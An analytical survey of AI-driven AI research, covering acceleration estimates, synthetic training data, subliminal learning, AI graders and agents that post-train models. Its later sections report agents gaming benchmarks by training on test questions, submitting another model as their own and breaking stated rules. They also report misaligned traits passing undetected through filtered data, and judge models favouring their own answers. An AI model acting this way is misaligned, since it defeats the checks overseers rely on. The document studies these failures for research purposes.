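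METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These are reasons for caution, but the alternative has been to rely on the companies. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from the firms that make it.

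The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the result because, from the released models alone, progress can look like a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Ruling that out requires looking at the unreleased models too.

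### What doubling the pace would require

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Models improve because developers find better methods and because they train with more computing power. In terms of growth rates,

total progress = progress in methods + growth in training compute

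Suppose training compute and methods used to contribute one unit of progress each, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

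Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because researchers find the easy improvements first, which is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

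She notes that this is close to the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff give informally. In March the median answer in Anthropic's survey was about four. Newer models may account for much of the increase, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker support than it looks.

Her calculation also depends on the computing power available for experiments, and this is where Karthik Tadepalli disagrees with METR. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he points out that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy or free up more chips to test them. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

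progress in methods = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company expands its research compute by the same factor, progress also rises by a factor of K, with 55% of the gain due to labour and 45% to chips. AI would then account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, which is less than half. The boost to researchers could also be much smaller. To make methods improve 2.5 times as fast, AI would have to multiply labour productivity by about 5.3 with no extra chips, but only by 2.5 if research compute grows by the same factor.

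METR is confident about training compute, but Tadepalli is talking about the chips that run experiments, so METR's confidence doesn't settle this question. But he infers the expansion in those chips largely from Anthropic's incentives. Chips are scarce, and those that run experiments can't also serve customers. If Anthropic couldn't get chips for experiments as fast as its researchers could use them, the estimate of AI's share goes back up.

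Part of the disagreement is over what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic's researchers lost Claude but kept the extra chips, they would still progress about one and a half times as fast as before, on Tadepalli's figures. If Claude had never been able to help, Anthropic would have had fewer ideas to test and less reason to buy the chips, and the pace might have been close to METR's 1.2. Both calculations can be right, because the first measures what AI contributes directly and the second also counts everything that followed from having it.

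The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection, doubting that AI assistance is needed to explain the change at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist recalls that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of that year. The cause then seemed to be reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

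METR partly agrees, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. It claims that AI has become the main reason progress is *still* fast. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, apparently without much help from agents, so a lasting speedup isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. METR may well have better grounds for its view, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted them.

Tom Davidson accepts more of METR's account in *Updates from METR report* (2026), and asks what it implies for recursive self-improvement. Some economists hold that extra research labour achieves little unless computing power grows with it. Davidson thinks the doubled pace refutes strong versions of that view, because labour accelerated while compute did not. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, that inference is much weaker. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and that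 AI systems improving their successors at an ever faster rate is "far from inevitable".

Evidence from a second lab, Google DeepMind, is hard to interpret. In October its progress index showed its models improving at a steady pace, in line with its risk report on Gemini 4 Argon. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, credited self-improvement with growing capabilities and faster launches. These accounts seem to differ, but they could both be true, because a lab can release models more often without improving them faster if each release is a smaller step. But if AI writes three quarters of Google's new code and progress is merely steady, heavy use of AI doesn't automatically produce the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

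### Who chooses the questions

These writers disagree about how much faster people work with AI, but none argues that AI was running Anthropic's research by itself. A steam engine multiplied what a mine could produce, but people still decided to dig for coal. The purpose test depends on who decides what to investigate.

People at OpenAI set its priorities, and they have shown that they can stop the work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training service and restored it only with new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August, further restrictions on its new Astra model cut the number of chips working on that class of model by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

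It is less clear who makes the smaller decisions. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model loses track of long documents. The agent proposes five possible causes and recommends testing the third. The researcher agrees, the test turns up something odd, and the agent suggests investigating that instead. After a month of this, the project may be about something the researcher had never thought of. The researcher will have approved every step, choosing from options the agent proposed.

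A better agent makes this more likely. If a model's suggestions beat the researcher's own 64% of the time, even in selected cases, a sensible researcher will follow them more often and have less and less reason to think of alternatives. A researcher who rejects some suggestions, and could explain why, is still setting the direction, while one who accepts them all has left it to the agent. Anthropic's ratings might put both researchers' projects at AL4.

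If the purpose of the research is described broadly enough, a person will always have set it. A company that gave its agents a building full of chips and told them to make the next model better would have set a goal, much as a board does when it tells a new chief executive to increase profits. But a goal that broad would leave the agents to decide whether to work on memory, mathematics or persuasion, and that decision would largely determine what kind of model came next.

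No lab reports having handed the choice of research questions over to AI. Agents did poorly when Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues gave them a similar choice on a small scale, so for now labs have a practical reason to leave it to their staff. That reason will weaken if agents get better at choosing.

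## AI that produces the training data

A lab's staff may choose every research question but have older models write much of the next model's training data. Developers use the term "synthetic data" for training material that a model has written or selected. This material shapes the new model more directly than code does, because changing the data changes the resulting model, whereas a faster training program produces much the same model sooner.

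In their account of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Owen and Bye list dataset creation among the research tasks that AI can already do. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

### Ways to make data with a model

The simplest way to produce training data with AI is to prompt a model for it, for example by requesting a textbook chapter on fractions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to write chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises.

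The same experiments used the model to rephrase web pages. A rambling forum post can become a clear question and answer, though the facts still come from the person who wrote the post. A model can also score pages without changing them. The developer then keeps only the pages with high scores, so the scoring determines what the next model is trained on without adding any text.

When a question has a known answer, developers can use rejection sampling. A model attempts the question many times, a program throws out the wrong attempts, and the next model trains on the full working of the correct ones. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, enough attempts will produce correct solutions to most of those problems, and a model trained on them should succeed more often.

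Models can write the practice tasks too, including the tests that decide whether an answer counts as correct.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often do this to get a smaller, cheaper model with much of the teacher's ability. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry far more information.

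### What went into DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used nearly all of these methods, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. The company produced a model called R1-Zero by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. During training, R1-Zero's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

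So the team used R1-Zero to generate training data for a better model. It collected thousands of problems, ran R1-Zero on each several times, and kept the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. The team trained the new model first on these examples and then with a round of reinforcement learning.

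That intermediate model produced the main dataset. The team sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, compared it with a reference solution. The team also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This left about 600,000 examples. The team then added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3. Three quarters of the final 804,745 examples were mathematics or code.

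The team trained a model on this set of 800,000 examples, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning to get R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it also used the examples to train existing Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from the US company Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The resulting models reasoned better than the versions Alibaba and Meta had tuned themselves.

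An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, helped build the practice tasks. DeepSeek had 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites but not the sites' hidden tests, so DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The team threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known faulty solutions.

People made the main choices here. They picked the subjects and set the rules for what to keep. They also chose to have the model reason in the first person, because users find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style reflects the company's engineering and may lead users to trust the model too much.

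The researchers could not have read all the examples, which average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion. At 250 words a minute, a full-time reader would need more than a century. The automatic checks on mathematics covered only the final answer, so a solution could reach the right number by an unusual method and still enter the training set.

DeepSeek trained its base model on some AI-written text without intending to. It took the training text from web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepts that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

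### How much of the data is synthetic

R1's 4.3 billion tokens equal only about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train its base model, but they did a lot to determine how the finished model reasons and answers. The synthetic share of a model's training data is therefore a poor guide to how much other models influenced it, and few developers publish that share.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the best recent figure for how much of a large model's training data is AI-generated. Arcee, a US company, trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which would be about 40% of the mix if all of them went into it. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text, so much of the content still came from people.

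At the other extreme is Monad, a very small model that the French company Pleias released in November 2025. Pleias trained it on 200 billion tokens, all of them synthetic, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a running list of what developers disclose. Other disclosures are vaguer. NVIDIA (2026) describes the more than 20 trillion training tokens for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model as a hybrid of automated, manually collected and synthetic data, a description that doesn't give the share of each.

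Good web text runs out, and a model gains less each time it trains on the same page again. Experiments suggest that some synthetic text helps and that the best amount depends on the model. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights did best when about 12.5% of its training text was synthetic, and one with 6 billion did best at about 25%.

### Model collapse

Two years earlier, many researchers had expected synthetic data to do harm. In July 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the last.

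When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain dialect, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the dialect. If so, the successor never learns of it and cannot pass it on. As this happens to many rare topics over many generations, the text becomes steadily more uniform.

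The remedy is to keep human text in the training data, because it restores what the models have dropped. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 studies in support of combining synthetic and real data. The best mixtures in *Continually self-improving AI* were also mostly human text, but its experiments covered only one generation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, still describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small fractions of synthetic data.

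The review's warning applies best to model output that gets into the data unnoticed, like the OpenAI answers in the web pages DeepSeek trained on. Developers who add synthetic data on purpose can keep the original human data and check what they add. They can also watch for collapse, which makes a model measurably worse, but a change that leaves the model's abilities intact is harder to spot.

### A preference passed through numbers

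Cloud, Le and colleagues reported such a change in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). The fuller account in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes how they produced it.

The researchers began with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter removed any reply that broke the required format, so the remaining replies contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of these replies. The student never received the instruction about owls.

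The researchers then asked the student to name its favourite animal, phrasing the question in 50 different ways. GPT-4.1 nano had answered "owl" 12% of the time before training, and did so more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same happened with other animals and with trees. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without any such instruction did not change in this way, so the owl teacher's numbers must have carried something that ordinary numbers did not.

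Cloud and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with a harmful trait. Their teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which earlier research had found also makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student still gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

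The version of the experiment closest to industrial practice used school mathematics. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept a solution only if its answer was correct and another model found nothing suspicious in it. This removed 56% of the teacher's solutions. Student models trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder. DeepSeek used a broadly similar procedure for R1, sampling solutions, checking the answers, and training on the ones that passed.

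Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. It seemed to require that teacher and student start from the same base model, or from very similar ones. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably influence Qwen, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights, did influence each other. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls, a different model should have been able to pick it up too. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt did not produce the effect either, so the model had to train on them.

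A theorem in the paper helps explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher then takes one small training step that makes it likelier to say "owl". Call the change in its weights Δ. Let J be the matrix that translates a small change in weights into a change in outputs on some set of inputs, such as requests for numbers. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference, its own step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two steps is

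Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves partly in the same direction. Imitating the teacher's numbers also makes the student slightly more likely to say "owl". If the two start with different weights, Δ no longer describes the gap between them and the argument no longer holds. The theorem covers one small step, whereas real training takes thousands, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

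### Whether the effect holds up

Other researchers have reproduced it, though not in every case. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the animal result in Qwen and then tested preferences for politicians. In one case the share of answers naming Donald Trump rose from 0.06% to about 78%. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers. But a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favoured them.

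*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adjusts a model with less computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 17 million. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed to the student model at some ranks, faded at others, and disappeared when all the weights were free to change. The surrounding text also mattered. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the standing instructions it had trained with, but in 13% when the researchers removed them.

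Companies that adjust all of a model's weights also have reason to worry. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, obtained the effect at every rank, and with all the weights being adjusted, by tuning the learning rate and the amount of data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it without LoRA. Nief and colleagues' results are better evidence that the effect is sensitive to training settings than that it is confined to LoRA.

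Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need to share a base model, using small models whose history they knew exactly. When the two came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and among these the median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, only 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared base is not necessary, but without one the effect through numbers is usually slight.

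When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, however, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers from the same model. Ordinary prose may also transmit traits between different models better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing a favourable view of Catholicism, Stalin or New York City between model families through normal-looking text. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used numbers and found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.

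DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train both R1 and its Qwen and Llama students. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, as was the intermediate model that wrote most of the reasoning in those examples, while the students were built on other bases. R1 did not necessarily inherit anything unwanted, but hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, as they do when a company trains a model on that model's own best answers.

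Such traits can also outlast the model that had them. Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to favour owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on numbers the first one generated, and continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the second in 56% and the tenth in 21%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because two of the three chains started from models chosen because most of their output passed the filter. Thompson's compiler also passed on a trick that was no longer in its source code, though Thompson had planned for it to survive.

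### What a developer can foresee

A developer who read every number in the owl experiment would not have found the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most common outputs by hand and asked a language model to look for hints, but neither method reliably found any. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

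Reading the training data can even mislead a reviewer about its effect. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that favoured dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and a student model trained on the paraphrases showed a 19 percentage point rise in its preference for dolphins. The rise was still 18 points when the text contradicted that preference, though anyone reviewing the text would have expected the student to like dolphins less.

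Statistics might reveal a trait that people miss when they read the data. In Tang and colleagues' smallest models, the teacher passed on much of its preference through how often it used each number, and a developer could compare those frequencies with a normal model's. A difference would be a reason for caution, but the developer could not tell from it whether the trait was a fondness for owls or something dangerous.

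It is also hard to predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues can partly predict this by testing whether altering the model's internal activity induces a trait directly. But *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* concludes that no method yet reliably predicts which traits a given training process will transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to carry less of the preference, but found that they carried more.

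A developer's critics can answer that the developer chose the teacher, has been able to read about subliminal learning since July 2025, and can test the student before releasing it. On this view the developer is like John with the unread booklet, who could not have predicted Mary's broken arm but could easily have learned that the button did something.

This answer is strong. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, eight simple questions were enough to reveal the misaligned students, and a developer could have asked the teacher the same questions before using its data. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests testing the teacher this way and tracking where data come from. A developer can also pick a teacher whose base model differs from the student's, which weakened the effect in most of the experiments with numbers.

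But a test can miss a trait that the student has acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a different trait from its teacher's, so a developer who knows the teacher's faults may still check for the wrong ones. In Vo and colleagues' chains, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed Qwen's standing instructions. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed the shift towards owls on every question, so a test of their answers without those instructions would have missed the trait.

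The risk is greater with AI agents, because they act as well as answer. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a student agent that acquired its teacher's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filtering. Developers also don't always choose the teacher, as DeepSeek's web pages show.

The foresight test gives different results for a model's abilities and its dispositions. DeepSeek could reasonably expect that 600,000 worked solutions would make a model better at mathematics and code. A developer can also foresee that a teacher model may pass on some unwanted trait. That risk is reason enough to test, and to record which model wrote each dataset so that a fault can be traced and the data replaced. But the developer still knows much less than a carpenter does about a hammer, because the developer cannot predict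 which trait will pass or whether the tests will catch it.

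## AI that grades and tunes its successors

A model can learn by imitating worked solutions in its training data. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. A program can often score mathematics or code, but it cannot check whether a reply was tactful or a refusal was justified, so developers use another model to grade these.

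### How a score becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a widely used training method called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, the grader scores each answer, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the model shifts towards the ones that scored 0.6 and 0.8. If all four get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

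With enough training, a model can end up producing whatever odd text the grader happens to overrate. Developers often guard against this with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The aim is then to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the grader's score for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The model in training is π, and the model it started from is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. It is the sum of π × log(π/π₀) over all possible answers, and it is zero when the models are identical. How heavily this difference counts against the score is set by β.

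If training ran until it could improve this quantity no further, each answer's new probability would be

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Because the score is in an exponent, small differences in score can have large effects. Suppose a model ends half of its answers to medical questions by telling the user to see a doctor, and the grader scores those answers 0.1 higher than the rest. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of that ending by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. With β at 0.02, the share rises to over 99%. If the developer keeps β at 0.05 and then trains a successor from the tuned model with the same grader, the share rises from 88% to 98%.

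Real training stops well before this theoretical optimum, so the actual shift may be smaller. But if the grader's bias about doctors is consistent, even a slight one is enough to cause it.

### Graders fitted to human ratings

The oldest kind of AI grader in common use is the reward model, which learns from human ratings. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps. People rank a model's possible outputs, the developer combines their rankings, a reward model learns from the combined rankings to score any output, and reinforcement learning then favours outputs with high scores.

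The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose the answer that ends with "see a doctor" in 52.5% of comparisons, the formula gives it a score about 0.1 higher. That slight preference is enough to produce the 88% in the example.

People choose the raters, write the instructions, check the work and settle disagreements, but they may not foresee what a model will learn from the ratings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the company's assistant learned to refuse controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

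Coyne distinguishes three purposes that raters' judgments might serve. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence, as a doctor does when rating medical answers, and designers would be irrational to ignore it. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, so that their verdict counts even when the designers disagree. Developers rarely say which purpose they intend, though it affects whom they should hire and whether they should average out disagreement.

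### Written principles

Bai and colleagues replaced some of the human raters with a model. RLHF typically needed tens of thousands of human labels, and they pointed out that nobody could summarise the combined effect of so many. They instead wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution.

The method had two stages. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its reply, and to rewrite the reply to remove it. In the rewritten reply, the assistant refused. The researchers repeated this with principles drawn at random, and trained a model on the final versions.

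In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of replies, and a model chose the less harmful reply in each pair according to one of the principles. Human raters still judged helpfulness, and both sets of judgments trained a preference model, which supplied the score for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

People still specified the principles, the test prompts and a few worked examples, and handled everything to do with helpfulness, but they no longer judged which of two replies was more harmful. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a wider group should rewrite them. They also warned that AI supervision automates decisions further and may obscure them.

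### Models that judge and correct themselves

A developer can also drop the separate grader and let a model score its own answers. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing it, as *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) explains. Some methods skip the judgment and reward the answer the model gives most often, or the one it is most confident in.

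Zweiger and colleagues consider all these methods fundamentally limited by how well the model can already judge. If seven attempts out of ten make the same mistake, a majority vote rewards the mistake and makes it more common. People still choose the questions and the voting rule, but the model gets no outside signal when it is wrong.

Hübotter and colleagues developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which brings in outside information while still using the model as its own teacher. It builds on the observation that a failed test often comes with an explanation, such as an error message naming the faulty line. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces this feedback to a single number for the whole answer.

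In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO then gives the same model the question, the feedback and its original answer, and calculates how probable each token of that answer now is. Most tokens are about as likely as before. The few responsible for including n become much less likely, and training moves the model towards these revised probabilities. Neither the model nor a stronger one has to write a corrected answer.

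On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The gap was smaller across science questions and tool use, where SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. GRPO did better on biology after five hours of training. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, presumably because larger models make better use of the feedback.

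People still choose the problems. In the programming experiments, running the code showed whether the model had made a mistake, and the model then worked out where. This is safer than letting the model do both, though it depends on having something outside the model that can detect a mistake.

SDPO is also the human invention that AI agents failed to match in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Owen and Bye report that even Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results.

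### Models that write their own training updates

In SDPO, people set the training procedure and the model supplies the correction. In SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, the model also chooses some of the procedure. It writes "self-edits" that specify the data for the next update and sometimes settings such as how fast to learn and how many passes to make through the data.

SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes notes listing what follows from it, and trains on those notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards notes that improved the answers, so the model gradually learns to write better ones. Accuracy rose from 33.5% with training on the passage alone to 47.0% with SEAL. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, perhaps because SEAL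 was trained to write notes for the specific model that would learn from them.

A second experiment used visual puzzles. The model picked from a menu of operations, such as rotating or flipping the examples, and chose the training settings. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. A configuration designed by people still did better. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

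The researchers supplied the passages, the questions and the menu of options, and fixed how an update changes the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the software around the model, but that SEAL restricts it to data and settings. If the model could also rewrite the questions, it could raise its reward by making them easier.

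### Agents told to tune a model

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the whole job of post-training, which is bigger than any of these methods. Each agent received a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models, with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, code, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agents could use any method except training on the test questions, altering the scoring software or swapping in another model.

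In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a Gemma model better at programming. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit, so Claude cut the set to 20,000 examples and later raised it to 30,000. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the Gemma model's score had risen from zero to 37.3%. Claude usage for the run cost $4.62.

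In the March 2026 paper, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across the benchmark. The versions tuned by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML conference, put the best agent at 27.9%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, but 18.1% when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. The agents therefore probably achieved much of their improvement by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, which a prompt can do almost as well.

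The agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, where a model has to call software with exactly the right inputs, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google had thousands of GPU-hours, but it was building a general assistant, and the agent was tuning for a single test. On creative writing, the models Opus 4.6 tuned averaged 7.8%, compared with 70.2% for the developers' versions.

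These agents predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the best score had already more than doubled in about six months, so the gap may have narrowed since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results by giving agents a more structured way of working. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* describes an agent that tuned a 30-billion-weight model over four rounds without human help. The result came eighth of about 4,000 in an NVIDIA reasoning contest, one point behind the best human team. The lab calls this a single result on one benchmark, which nobody has replicated.

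The agents also broke the rules. An AI judge audited their code and flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which test questions had got into the training data. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems and changed only the function names. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted a finished model from Qwen's developers and recorded this in a code comment. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in a run that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but used them for this several hours later. The instruction had probably dropped out of the text it could access.

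Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so these violations should not have inflated the results, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, where it got its 89%, so that figure deserves some caution even though the run behind it presumably passed the audit.

People specified the base model, the test, the time limit and the rules. The agent chose the data, the method and any reward. Most agents chose conservatively, relying almost entirely on example answers. Only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, with simple checks for correct answers as the reward. An agent tuning a model for tact or caution would have no such check, so it would have to pick a grader and would therefore help decide what counts as good behaviour.

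### Graders with preferences of their own

Graders differ in ways that matter for this choice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one.

A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate this from bias. Ansari and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing judgments of the same answer:

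bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other models place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Giving the models five criteria to judge by did not remove the bias, and telling them which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

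A model may favor its own answers because it judges them by the same learned standards it used to write them. Recognition may also play a part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on programming problems, self-preference was much stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own. The preference also persisted when the researchers compared texts that the judge found similarly predictable, so familiar wording does not fully explain it.

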